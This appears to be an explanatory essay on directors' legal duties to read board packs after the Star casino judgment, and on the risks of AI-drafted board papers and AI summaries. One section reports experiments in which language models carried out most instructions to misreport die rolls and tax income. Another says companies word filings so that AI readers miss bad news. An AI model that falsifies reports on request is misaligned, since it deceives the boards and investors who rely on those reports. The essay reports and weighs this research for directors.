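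This rule comes from *ASIC v Healey*, a 2011 Federal Court decision about the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group that had borrowed heavily. The main company's accounts for the year to June 2007 listed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year, and a sister company's accounts did the same with about A$500 million. The main company's accounts also failed to disclose that it had guaranteed about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debt after the year ended. The directors approved these accounts. They told the court that they had relied on the finance staff and the auditors, and that the papers were long and complex. Justice John Middleton found that they had breached their duties. They knew, or should have known, about the debts from other papers, so a careful reading of the accounts should have led them to ask why so little debt appeared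 as short-term.

Middleton held that a board can control the information it receives and take more time to read it, according to AICD's *What can be done about expanding board packs and information overload?*. Fifteen years later, Lee quoted him and wrote that these "sage remarks appear to have fallen on deaf ears". Lee also described modern board packs as "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps", according to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*.

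Most of the practical responsibility falls on the chair, who sets the agenda and must ensure that directors have enough information and enough time to discuss it. Lee also sees the company secretary's role as critical, because it helps keep the board's work separate from management's. At Star this safeguard was weak from the start, because the company secretary was one of the executives who kept information from the board.

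HSF Kramer advises boards to encourage management to distil long packs to what is relevant, but management will then normally decide what counts as relevant. Star's directors received KPMG's reports as short summaries that left out the findings about junkets. A director has at least a chance of finding an awkward fact on page 180 of a 235-page pack, but if the pack is cut to 40 pages, the director depends even more on the judgement and honesty of whoever shortened it. Boards could reduce this risk by keeping the full documents available and having someone outside management check the summaries occasionally, though that requires time or staff that most directors lack.

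### What Lee said about AI

Lee's discussion of overload led him to AI. He wrote that it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors use AI informally to prepare for meetings. Sharry and colleagues describe this as the first Australian case to consider AI in a board setting.

The judge saw considerable potential for AI to help directors, and thought that its "principled and transparent use" could solve part of the problem of overload. He found nothing inherently objectionable in such help.

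He objected to directors relying on AI summaries privately, with no agreed rules, and warned against the "quiet normalisation" of the practice. He advised boards to discuss AI openly and adopt a formal policy instead of tolerating what he called "shadow" use. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) recommends that the policy also cover managers who use AI to prepare the pack. Deloitte's survey of American companies showed that many boards still have no such policy.

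He also didn't want AI to become an excuse for sending directors too much. Management should provide information that directors can digest without AI. Otherwise an AI summary would make an overlong pack bearable, and nobody would have a reason to shorten it. This worry is realistic, since directors would stop complaining about the length to the people who prepare the pack.

Lee said that the duty of care is personal. Technology can help a director understand the papers, he wrote, but "it cannot displace judgment". He warned that directors who use AI summaries instead of reading the papers carefully may increase their legal risk.

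None of this decided the case. HSF Kramer notes that AI played no part in it, and Maddocks describes the passages as general comments. Such remarks are obiter dicta, meaning they were not needed to reach the result, so later courts may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them. The rejection of the directors' argument about volume was arguably not needed either, because they won anyway. However, it carries more weight than the comments on AI because it repeats a rule that helped decide *Healey*.

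Lawyers have drawn somewhat different advice from the judge's remarks. Sharry and colleagues list many possible uses for AI, such as searching a pack for anomalies, finding out whether the board has considered a similar acquisition before, or turning papers into audio for directors to hear while travelling. Maddocks sees "no clear pathway" for directors who want to use AI in their duties, and warns that anyone who relies solely on a summary runs a significant risk of liability. Both expect directors to read the papers, and they disagree mainly about how encouraging the judge was.

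It is harder to say how much directors must still read. Mallesons concludes that AI doesn't excuse them from reading papers in full. Yet Lee also wrote that the "modalities of reading and examining material" might change, which could allow a director to use an approved tool to decide which appendices to study closely. No court has ruled on a director who did this and missed something important. The cautious course is to read everything and use AI afterwards, but that saves no time, and directors want summaries mainly because they are short of time.

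Sharry and colleagues warn that courts and regulators may be able to obtain directors' private AI chats, just as they can obtain emails. A record of a director's questions could help to prove diligence. It could also show that the director had noticed a problem and done nothing, or had asked for a half-page summary of a paper that needed an hour's reading.

At Star, an AI summary could have filled only one of the important gaps. It might have highlighted the note about Qin's detention in the December 2017 pack, though a bad summary would have left the note out with the rest of the appendices. Experiments on the accuracy of current systems can show how often they pick out such details. Even an accurate summary of the board packs could not have supplied the missing KPMG findings or disclosed the email to the bank.

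### Why the directors were not liable

Lee rejected the directors' main excuse but still dismissed the case against them because of what ASIC had to prove.

Directors may rely on management's information and advice without checking it, unless they know, or ought to know, of something that would make a careful person suspicious, which lawyers call a red flag. ASIC argued that the requests to raise the two credit limits should have prompted directors to ask whether Star ought to be dealing with these operators at all. Lee thought this view was "clouded by hindsight". Both men were long-standing customers, and the question before the board was whether they could repay. A reasonable director would have assumed that management was still checking their backgrounds and would raise any serious problem. The note about Qin could not have affected the vote on his credit limit, because the directors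 received it a month later.

ASIC also had to show that a reasonable director who knew only what these directors knew would have taken the particular steps it listed. According to the court's official summary, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, a director's failure to take a step is irrelevant to this question if a reasonable person would have taken it only with information the director did not have.

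ASIC's own case made this hard to overcome. In the same proceedings, it accused the executives of withholding important information from the board and the board of failing to act on the risks. Lee acknowledged the tension between these claims. Both can be true if directors had enough information to be suspicious but not enough to know all the facts. But the more fully ASIC proved that the executives had withheld information, the harder it became to show that the directors should have recognised the risks.

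Together, *Healey* and the Star judgment make directors responsible for what is in their papers, however long, but mostly not for what management left out. Centro's directors had the facts about the company's debts but approved accounts that contradicted those facts. At Star, the executives did not pass the most serious facts on to the board. Enron's directors would have fallen between the two, because their papers contained some warnings but management withheld other facts.

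This division is fair to a director whom management has deceived, but it could reward boards for learning little. A director who receives few warnings has little duty to investigate, so one who cares mainly about legal safety might prefer a pack without awkward details. Lee's answer is that directors must also take reasonable steps to be able to guide and monitor management. In a different case, a regulator might argue that a board breached this duty by accepting poor information for years, even if no single paper contained a warning sign. That argument remains open because Lee attributed the failure of the claims partly to the way ASIC had framed its case.

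In the penalty judgment, Lee explained that clearing the non-executive directors "did not involve any endorsement" of the board's governance. Because a casino is an obviously risky business, he had expected its directors to press management harder on whether it was acting lawfully and ethically. The minutes showed little sign that they had. One director, Richard Sheppard, had questioned how Star assessed junket operators' credit, and Lee remarked that this stood out because it was exceptional.

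That criticism rests on incomplete evidence. None of the non-executive directors testified, so nobody could cross-examine them about whether they had opened the appendix on Qin. Only the former chair provided a written statement. Lee therefore relied on minutes that he found short on detail, and he admitted that some of what happened in the meetings remained unclear. The directors may have asked more questions than the minutes record, as happened in at least one discussion at Enron. The judgment makes clear what the law expects of a director who receives a 235-page pack, but it can't establish how much of that pack Star's directors read.

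The judgment puts two pressures on executives that are hard to reconcile. Lee wanted shorter packs, but he also penalised Bekier and Martin for what they had failed to tell the board. Their duty was to make sure the directors actually knew about serious risks, and an unmarked appendix does not achieve that. Responding to the decision by adding more material would therefore misread it, but may still look safest to a nervous executive deciding whether to cut a page.

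## Board papers that managers write with AI

When Paula Martin cut the passages on Suncity from a Star board paper, the colleague who had drafted them could tell what the directors were missing. A manager who drafts with a language model may not need a junior colleague, in which case fewer people will know what the paper leaves out.

No published study appears to have measured how AI changes board papers. The evidence comes from surveys of people who handle the papers and from research on other kinds of writing, such as job applications, political arguments and public company filings.

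### From company data to the board pack

Suppose a retailer's new warehouse is late and over budget, and the manager in charge must write a paper asking the board for more money.

The manager first needs the spending figures and would normally ask the finance team for them. In the July 2026 guidance, Pantelides reports a suggestion that AI could fill in parts of a paper by pulling performance figures directly from the company's data. This saves time, but the manager then has to notice problems that an accountant might have mentioned, such as a figure that leaves out the builder's unpaid invoices.

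Pantelides advises managers to write board papers themselves and use AI for prompts and advice. Some companies already go further with investor documents. According to The Trusted Professional's *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*, ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have AI draft their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit. Editing is quicker, but a manager who has to write down why a warehouse is late must first work out the reason, while one who edits a draft can accept any plausible reason. AI will also turn a vague brief into a paper that looks complete, which may hide that the manager never understood what the board wanted.

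The executive summary comes next and should fit on one page. Pantelides is happy for AI to write the first draft. *When risk gets lost in the noise* (Shackell and Williams, 2026), a law firm's note, reports that some Australian management teams have started to use AI to draft these summaries and to pick out the main risks for the pack. But a busy director may read only the summary. If it leaves out the builder's money troubles, only someone who compares it with the full paper will notice, and usually only the author has both the knowledge and a reason to check.

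The sponsoring executive then reviews the paper. Gaps are easier to see in a clumsy draft, but AI can cover them with smooth prose. Pantelides holds that the executive who presents a paper owns its content and must ensure that it is accurate and reflects their own views, and that AI changes this no more than typing or word processing did. That is right about responsibility, but AI, unlike a word processor, can make things up, such as a reason for a delay. Many sponsors also lack the time to check papers, and the rule doesn't give them more.

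Finally, the company secretary can use AI to look for structural weaknesses and to shorten a long report to fit the board's template, but must then check that the meaning hasn't changed. A secretary can see that a paper has no section on risk but usually can't know whether the building costs are right. Several people may therefore approve a paper that only the author has compared with the underlying data. Enron's controls had a similar weakness, because its chief accounting officer mainly checked that the right managers had signed.

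### Papers whose authors don't mention AI

The guidance also calls for a person to review every AI output before it reaches the board, and for staff to be open about where they have used AI. It recommends approved tools and, where possible, a ban on personal accounts. Most organisations seem to fall well short of this. Only 5% of the company secretaries and directors who responded were confident that their organisation used AI smartly in board reporting, while 46% thought it did not and 49% saw room for improvement. Pantelides describes unacknowledged use of AI as widespread, but the evidence for this is what people said at roundtables.

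Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on British and Swedish parliamentary documents from before language models existed and on AI-written versions of the same documents. Using it on recent texts, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI writing in both parliaments from 2022 onwards. A company with an archive of old board papers could try the same method. It would work better for estimating how common undisclosed AI writing is than for accusing a particular manager, because such classifiers can be wrong about a single document.

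Managers have a reason not to disclose that they used AI, since directors might think less of the paper or of them. Directors would also learn very little from a label such as "AI-assisted". They would learn more from a note stating that AI drafted the summary and that the project manager checked each figure against the accounts.

### Asking a machine for a better result

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people become less honest when a machine reports for them. In the first experiment, 597 Americans each watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

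One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do it, and the researchers varied how they gave it instructions.

| Who reported, and how participants instructed the program | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Program, told which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Program, trained on the participant's choice of an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
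| Program, set with a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

The researchers attribute the difference to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without spelling out the lie as they would by writing the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6". The 15% probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, and even a person who stopped one step short of full accuracy was classed as a partial cheat. The result still held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial.

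Managers instruct language models in words, as 390 participants did in a third experiment. The participants described about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human. In this die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out about 25 to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

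For a manager who wants a favourable report, the 25% is a better guide than the dial. But a request to "put this in the best light" is vague in the same way as the dial, because it leaves the model to decide how. A die roll has one right answer, while the manager of the late warehouse could mislead the board using only true statements. This is easier to justify to oneself than lying, so managers might do it more often than participants cheated. However, the participants were anonymous and played for cents, while managers can lose their jobs and be fined, as Bekier and Martin were. Because of these differences, the percentages can't be applied to managers.

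The finding that models comply with dishonest requests seems more likely to apply to board papers. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse an open request to falsify a figure. But a request for an upbeat paper looks ordinary, and the model can't flag the omission of a fact the manager never gave it. An employee who knew about the builder's money troubles might object, or tell somebody. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A company that keeps its chat records could later find out what the manager asked for.

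The researchers also tried adding warnings. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity worked on GPT-4, but the other three models still mostly misreported the rolls. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company could build similar bans into its own drafting tool, such as a ban on leaving out a missed deadline. But it would have to anticipate each omission, and a manager could avoid the ban by using a personal account.

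Evidence from public companies is more reassuring. *More Than Human* examines earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, in which executives discussed results with investors. AI-written language was more positive than other language, but managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it. Perhaps people who want to mislead prefer to choose their own words. However, investors can sue over a misleading call but never see board papers, so managers may be less careful in those papers. The positive tone could be a more common problem than deliberate deception, since a manager who doesn't mean to deceive anyone might still send the board a paper that is more positive than the facts justify.

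### When good writing is no longer a sign of competence

Directors judge managers partly by their papers. A clear explanation of the delay used to suggest that the manager understood it, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model this with a simple equation for a written pitch:

quality of the pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

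The reader wants to know how expert the writer is but sees only the quality of the pitch. If AI helps less expert writers slightly more than experts, pitches become more alike and the reader learns less about the writer's expertise. The reader learns more if AI helps experts much more, because the differences between pitches then grow.

Experiments in 2023 tested which of these happens. In them, 343 people wrote job applications or pitches for new businesses. Each person wrote about a field they knew and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people, with experience in hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. These evaluators' errors increased by 4 to 9% when the writers had ChatGPT, and demand for more expensive evidence, such as background checks, rose by about 6 to 9%. But the evaluators became more accurate about writers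 from countries where English is not the main language, because ChatGPT helped the experts among those writers most.

These effects are small, and the pitches were poor evidence of expertise even without AI. The paper's table of errors gives an average squared error of 0.304 without ChatGPT and 0.307 with it. Answering "50%" every time would have produced a lower error, 0.25. The share of judgements that were both confident and correct fell more clearly, from 22% to 19%. Directors also have more evidence than these evaluators had, since they meet senior managers repeatedly and see their results.

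Unlike many directors, the evaluators knew which writers had been able to use ChatGPT, because the researchers told them. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI is now widely used. If directors are similar, they won't make much allowance for AI unless someone tells them it was used.

Honest writers can also lose from this. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters. A strong letter costs the professor 4 units of effort and a weak one costs nothing. The professor gains 10 units if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one, and half the students are strong. Employers consider a strong letter with probability p, which settles at the level where the professor gains nothing by overpraising a typical student:

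- Without AI: 6p − 4 = 0, so p = 2/3, and the professor's expected gain is ½ × (10 × 2/3 − 4) = 4/3
- With AI, which cuts the cost of a strong letter to 1: 6p − 1 = 0, so p = 1/6, and the expected gain is ½ × (10 × 1/6 − 1) = 1/3

AI has made recommendation letters easier for professors to write, but employers give the letters much less weight because they know that praise now takes little effort. A board could likewise give less weight to a careful paper that took a manager a week if directors can't distinguish it from one that took ten minutes.

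Boards can better judge whether managers understand what they report by asking them questions. Irons found in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* that after GPT-4 was released in 2023, AI-like text became more common in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls, but not in their answers to questions. A manager who doesn't understand a delay reported in a board paper will find it harder to hide this in a live discussion, if the board leaves time for one.

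### Persuading with more claims

The warehouse manager also wants the board to approve the money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 online text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal out of 100 before and after the chat. AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, participants could donate to charity from a £1 bonus, and AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than canvassers did.

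The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

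Unlike an AI in conversation, a board paper can't answer a director's objections, and directors can read it at their own pace and discuss it with colleagues before they decide. They may also know more about the subject than a typical survey participant, and AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points against 7.0. The effects faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a board usually votes within days of reading a paper, too soon for that fading to help much.

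Nobody has shown that directors find a paper more persuasive when it makes more claims. If they do, a manager who wants approval has a reason to let AI add supporting arguments, and the board would need time to check each one. A page limit might then protect directors better than a rule about balanced wording, although managers could still move the extra arguments to an appendix.

### When managers write for the directors' software

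Managers may also start to adapt their papers to the AI tools that directors use to read them. Companies have already done something similar for investors. Many investment firms use software to download filings and measure their tone. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that machine downloads of American annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016.

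Cao, Jiang and colleagues, in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used less wording that software would count as negative. Two events helped them link the change to the software. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, which gave investors and companies a shared standard. In 2018, Google released BERT, an early language model that could judge tone from context. Wording changed more at companies with more to gain from a positive tone, such as those that needed outside finance, and at companies with less risk of being sued.

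Before managers would word board papers to suit software in the same way, they would have to believe that directors rely on it. Many can't be sure, since most of the public-company respondents in Deloitte's survey did not know whether directors had used AI. Managers would also need to know how wording affects the software's output. They have no public word list, but they can run a draft through the company's approved tool and reword it until the summary no longer mentions, for example, an overspend. Finally, they would need to expect that directors won't read the original and that nobody will punish them if the rewording is discovered. A board that reads the papers as well as the summaries therefore removes much of the incentive, and it can also catch errors that AI makes when it condenses a pack.

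The effect could also be harmless or even useful, since clear headings and consistent figures help people as well as software. The risk is that managers will reword bad news so that a summary omits it.

### Catching problems before the board does

AI can also improve a paper before it reaches the directors. Pantelides describes tools that warn an author when a draft is getting too long, says too little about the consequences, or dwells on successes and neglects failures. One roundtable participant found AI "quite good at identifying the gaps". In the warehouse paper, AI might point out that the manager asks for more money without giving a new completion date or explaining what happens if the builder fails.

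Many people who write board papers get little help of this kind from other people. In the survey behind the guidance, 47% of respondents thought their packs covered implications too thinly, and 54% said the key messages were buried. Only 26% of organisations offered training to the people who write the papers, and 43% gave them structured feedback. In organisations without such feedback, 81% of respondents rated their packs weak or poor, compared with 48% in organisations with it. This doesn't prove that feedback improves papers, because better-run organisations may be more likely to give it. But a tool that comments on every draft would at least reach managers who now get no comments. Board Intelligence sells such tools, and the case for them rests on users' impressions rather than on a trial comparing papers written with and without them.

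These warnings are more useful when the tool can read the source documents as well as the draft, and when someone other than the author sees them. At Star, such a tool could have compared the summaries of KPMG's reports with the reports themselves and flagged the missing findings on junkets. If the warning had gone only to the author, the author could have ignored it. Sending it to the company secretary would normally be safer, but Star's company secretary was Martin, so it would have had to go to the chair or another non-executive director.

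## AI summaries that directors read in place of the papers

A drafting tool can point out gaps in a paper before it reaches the board. A director with four hours to read 220 pages may then use another tool to summarize the paper. How much the director loses by reading only the summary depends on which errors it contains and whether a reader could notice them without opening the paper.

### How a model shortens a document

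A language model summarises a board paper one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from those likely to come next given the paper, the director's request and what it has written so far. It doesn't normally list every fact in the paper and decide which to drop, so the process doesn't guarantee that the summary will include every important fact or that its figures will match the paper's.

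A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. At about 400 words a page and 1.3 tokens a word, the average board pack comes to roughly 115,000 tokens, which many current models can process at once. For longer documents, software can split the text into chunks, have the model summarise each chunk and combine the results. If the director asks a question instead, some tools search the pack for relevant passages and give the model only those.

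*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries about 4% as long as the originals. At that rate, a 220-page board pack would become nine pages. The table uses the late warehouse to show how a summary can go wrong.

| Error | Example | Could a director who reads only the summary notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | It gives a completion date that the paper doesn't contain | Sometimes, if the date conflicts with something they know |
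| Omission | It leaves out the builder's money troubles | Only if they already expect the subject to come up |
| Overgeneralisation | "The new system cut costs at two sites" becomes "the new system cuts costs" | Almost never |
| Changed emphasis | It dwells on progress and mentions the overspend in passing | Rarely, perhaps by comparing it with earlier reports |
| Neglect by position | A warning on page 180 has no effect on the summary | No |

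AI summaries still invent facts, and this error gets the most attention. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gave its own unpublished text to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi, asked each for an abstract, and found factual errors when it checked the results against the text. An invented statement is also the easiest of these errors to catch because somebody can look it up, whereas a director has nothing to look up when the summary leaves something out.

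Older tests are a poor guide to how well current models find facts. In early 2024 ASIC, the Australian regulator, tested how well Llama 2 summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and assessors preferred summaries written by people. Llama 2 could read only about 4,000 tokens, or some eight pages, at a time. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) asked a newer model about a single paragraph in documents of 128,000 tokens, and it gave the right facts for all 12 companies they tested. Current models can therefore find a detail in a long board pack when someone asks about it. It is less certain that they will include the detail in a general summary or preserve its meaning.

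### Conclusions that lose their limits

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader than the original:

- a statement about a particular number or group becomes a general one
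- a past result ("the drug reduced pain") becomes a present fact ("the drug reduces pain")
- a finding becomes a recommendation

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 of the 100 summaries contained one. That rose to 75 when they asked it to work step by step, and to 80 when they asked it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models tested with different prompts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. A director who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore trust the summary more even though it is worse.

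Broad conclusions were 69 to 73 percentage points more common in Llama 3.3's summaries than in the abstracts, but never more than 20 points more common in the Claude models' summaries. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. At a temperature of zero, which makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a commonly used higher setting. Most people who use a chatbot through its ordinary website can't change the temperature.

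Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full articles with experts' summaries written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles. The comparison covered only GPT models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

The test was strict. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" was enough to fail it, and many such changes would mislead nobody. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier. But board papers often contain claims whose limits matter. A pilot at 12 shops may justify a larger pilot but not a national launch. A director who reads that the new checkout "reduces theft" can't tell which the evidence supports.

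### Changed tone and emphasis

A summary can also get every fact right and still sound more positive or negative than its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.9% of cases.

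Most changes were to or from neutral, and very few summaries turned good news into bad or bad news into good. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 13.1% of the interview summaries made a negative interview neutral, and between 7.3% and 8.6% made a neutral one negative. Making bad news neutral is more dangerous for a board, because a director will probably not look further into a paper that sounds routine. The four models were small or already old in 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared a wider range of 27 models on news stories. The models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis that steers how a reader sees an event, than summaries by people did.

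The order of the material can also affect a summary. Alessa and colleagues found that about 6% of summaries were clearly closer in content to the first third of the text than to the middle. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that models' summaries of several news articles leaned towards the article that came first. A board pack is a set of documents that usually opens with the chief executive's report. If the effect carries over, a summary of the pack would lean towards management's own overview, though nobody has tested this on board papers.

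Some companies already exploit such weaknesses by drafting filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026).

### Tests on company reports in 2026

Company filings are closer to board papers than news or medical articles are. Lee and colleagues took 300 management discussions from the quarterly reports of the large American companies in the S&P 100, and 297 transcripts of their earnings calls. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each document supported a negative, neutral or positive view of the company, then made the same judgement from an AI summary. A model may also judge the same document differently the second time, so the researchers measured that as well.

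| What the judging model read the second time | View changed, quarterly reports | View changed, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written with an instruction to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an AI that checked them against the document | 19.5% | 19.9% |

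An ordinary summary changed the view of a quarterly report more than four times as often as rereading did. The researchers traced part of the problem to missing context, meaning the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts that help a reader interpret a headline result. Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When they added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the view, the original view returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in only 16 to 19%.

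Raising the limit from five bullet points to 40 did not solve the problem, because views still changed much more often than they did on rereading. Asking for caveats and comparisons worked better, at least for the quarterly reports, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's general request for accuracy had backfired. A director should therefore probably ask for specific things, such as the conditions attached to each forecast. The most careful method cost $9.07 for all 300 quarterly reports, or about three cents each.

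The judges in this test were AI models, and people might have reacted differently to the same summaries. The summaries in the table came from two of the cheaper models of 2026, and stronger ones may do better. A three-way verdict on a company's prospects is also cruder than most board decisions. But the comparison with rereading is a good control, and Peters and Chin-Yee found a similar loss of caveats in AI summaries of scientific research.

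Liu and Liu tested how a warning's effect on an AI model's recommendation changes as the text around it gets longer. For each of 12 American companies, they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They placed it in a short version of the company's annual report, then added up to 126,000 tokens of unrelated accounting and legal text. In a document of 2,000 tokens, the warning raised a small model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. At 32,000 tokens and above, its effect was no larger than that of an irrelevant paragraph, though the model could still state the facts of the warning when asked directly.

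The same thing happened with real warnings in 20 complete annual reports. More capable models did better. One commercial model raised its estimate of the chance of default by 6.1 points with the short document and by 3.2 points, about half as much, with the longest.

An AI may reliably answer "What does the pack say about our loan conditions?" but not "Is there anything in the pack I should worry about?" Directors need to ask the second question when nobody has mentioned a problem. A correct answer to the first could also make a director trust the answer to the second too much.

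In Liu and Liu's experiments, the way a tool processed the pack made a large difference. Splitting the document into chunks and summarising each one removed the warning's influence at every document length, because the summaries the model used for its judgement left the warning out. Giving the model more time to reason did not help. Restating the facts of the warning just before asking for the judgement did, raising its effect in the longest document to 8.5 points. However, the researchers knew which warning to restate. The nearest equivalent for a director would be to have the tool list every risk, with amounts and page numbers, before asking which are serious. That seems sensible, but the experiments did not test it.

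### Evidence that summaries help

The best-known evidence for AI summaries of company reports comes from a paper that has since been withdrawn. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's summaries were much shorter than the originals and explained share price movements better, which would mean that much of the original text was padding that hid the useful information. Nikolaev withdrew the paper on 9 October 2025, after one of the three researchers tried and failed to replicate the key results. The withdrawal doesn't show that summaries are harmful, but the paper is no longer evidence that they help.

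A field experiment in China offers better support. In *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures*, Wong, Yi and colleagues (2024) studied 1,105 listed companies that held online meetings with investors about their annual reports, which average about 200 pages. The meeting pages of 762 randomly chosen companies linked to a five-point AI summary. Investors asked an average of 19.9 questions at those meetings and 14.3 at the others, a difference of 39%. The researchers estimate the increase at 46%.

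The questions also improved in some ways. Investors were more likely to ask about negative points than positive ones, and 57% of questions matched a topic in the summary, compared with 50% at the other companies. Managers gave longer answers with more figures and evidence. Investors who had asked nothing the year before followed the summaries most closely, while more experienced investors asked about other subjects. A non-executive director new to an industry might benefit in the same way.

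The draft is preliminary, and it counts questions rather than measuring what investors understood. Only about one in ten participants clicked on the summary, so such a large effect is a little surprising. More questions would still be valuable on many boards, since directors in the Israeli minutes asked for further information on only 8% of items.

*Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*, by Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp, reports another experiment, which tested the worry that people who get a summary stop reading. The participants were graduate business students who were given financial news articles, according to LeCompte. AI summaries increased readers' confidence and how much they remembered of the full article, according to a seminar notice from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Those readers had the article as well, and a news article is short.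 The result supports placing a summary at the top of a board paper more than it supports replacing the paper.

Lee and colleagues also tested summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. With summaries made by their most careful method, the forecasts matched actual returns 8.3% better than with the full documents, but ordinary summaries made the forecasts worse. Some of the researchers work for investment and AI companies, so an independent test would be useful. *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* (Ko, Gao and Leung, 2026) found that profit forecasts became less accurate and differed more from each other after AI summaries of earnings calls appeared. Those results are preliminary, and other changes over the same period might explain them.

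### A summary compared with half the pack

A director with four hours reads only about 120 pages of the 220-page board pack, so the realistic alternative to an AI summary is often reading a little over half the pack. Lawyers and advisers instead compare the summary with a careful reading of everything. Maddocks reports the court's view in the Star case that a summary is no substitute for such a reading, and DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz give directors the same advice in *Using AI in the Boardroom*, written for the accounting firm PwC.

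Suppose that an AI summary misses one serious warning in ten. This figure is invented, because no study has measured the rate for board packs. Suppose also that a warning is equally likely to be on any page, and that directors notice every warning on the pages they read. The chance of missing a given warning is then:

- Reading 120 pages and no summary: 100 ÷ 220 = 45%
- Reading only the summary: 10%
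- Reading 120 pages and the summary: 45% × 10% = 4.5%

On these assumptions, the summary would have to miss nearly half of all warnings before it did worse than four hours of reading. In practice directors choose which pages to read, and choosing well would improve their odds of finding a warning. But a warning can be in an appendix that looks safe to skip, as the note about Qin's detention at Star was. The best result comes from using the summary to choose what to read in the four hours.

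A director reading alone is more likely to miss a given warning than the AI summary is, but a group of directors can be less likely to miss it. If the four members of an audit committee each read a different random 120 pages, each has a 45% chance of missing the warning, and the chance that all four miss it is 0.45⁴, or about 4%. If all four rely on the same AI summary, the chance is 10%, because they all miss the same things. Directors tend to skip the same pages, so the true figure for reading is probably higher than 4%, but giving the whole board a single summary still makes it harder for one director to catch what another misses. A chair could preserve some of that benefit by asking each director to read certain papers in full.

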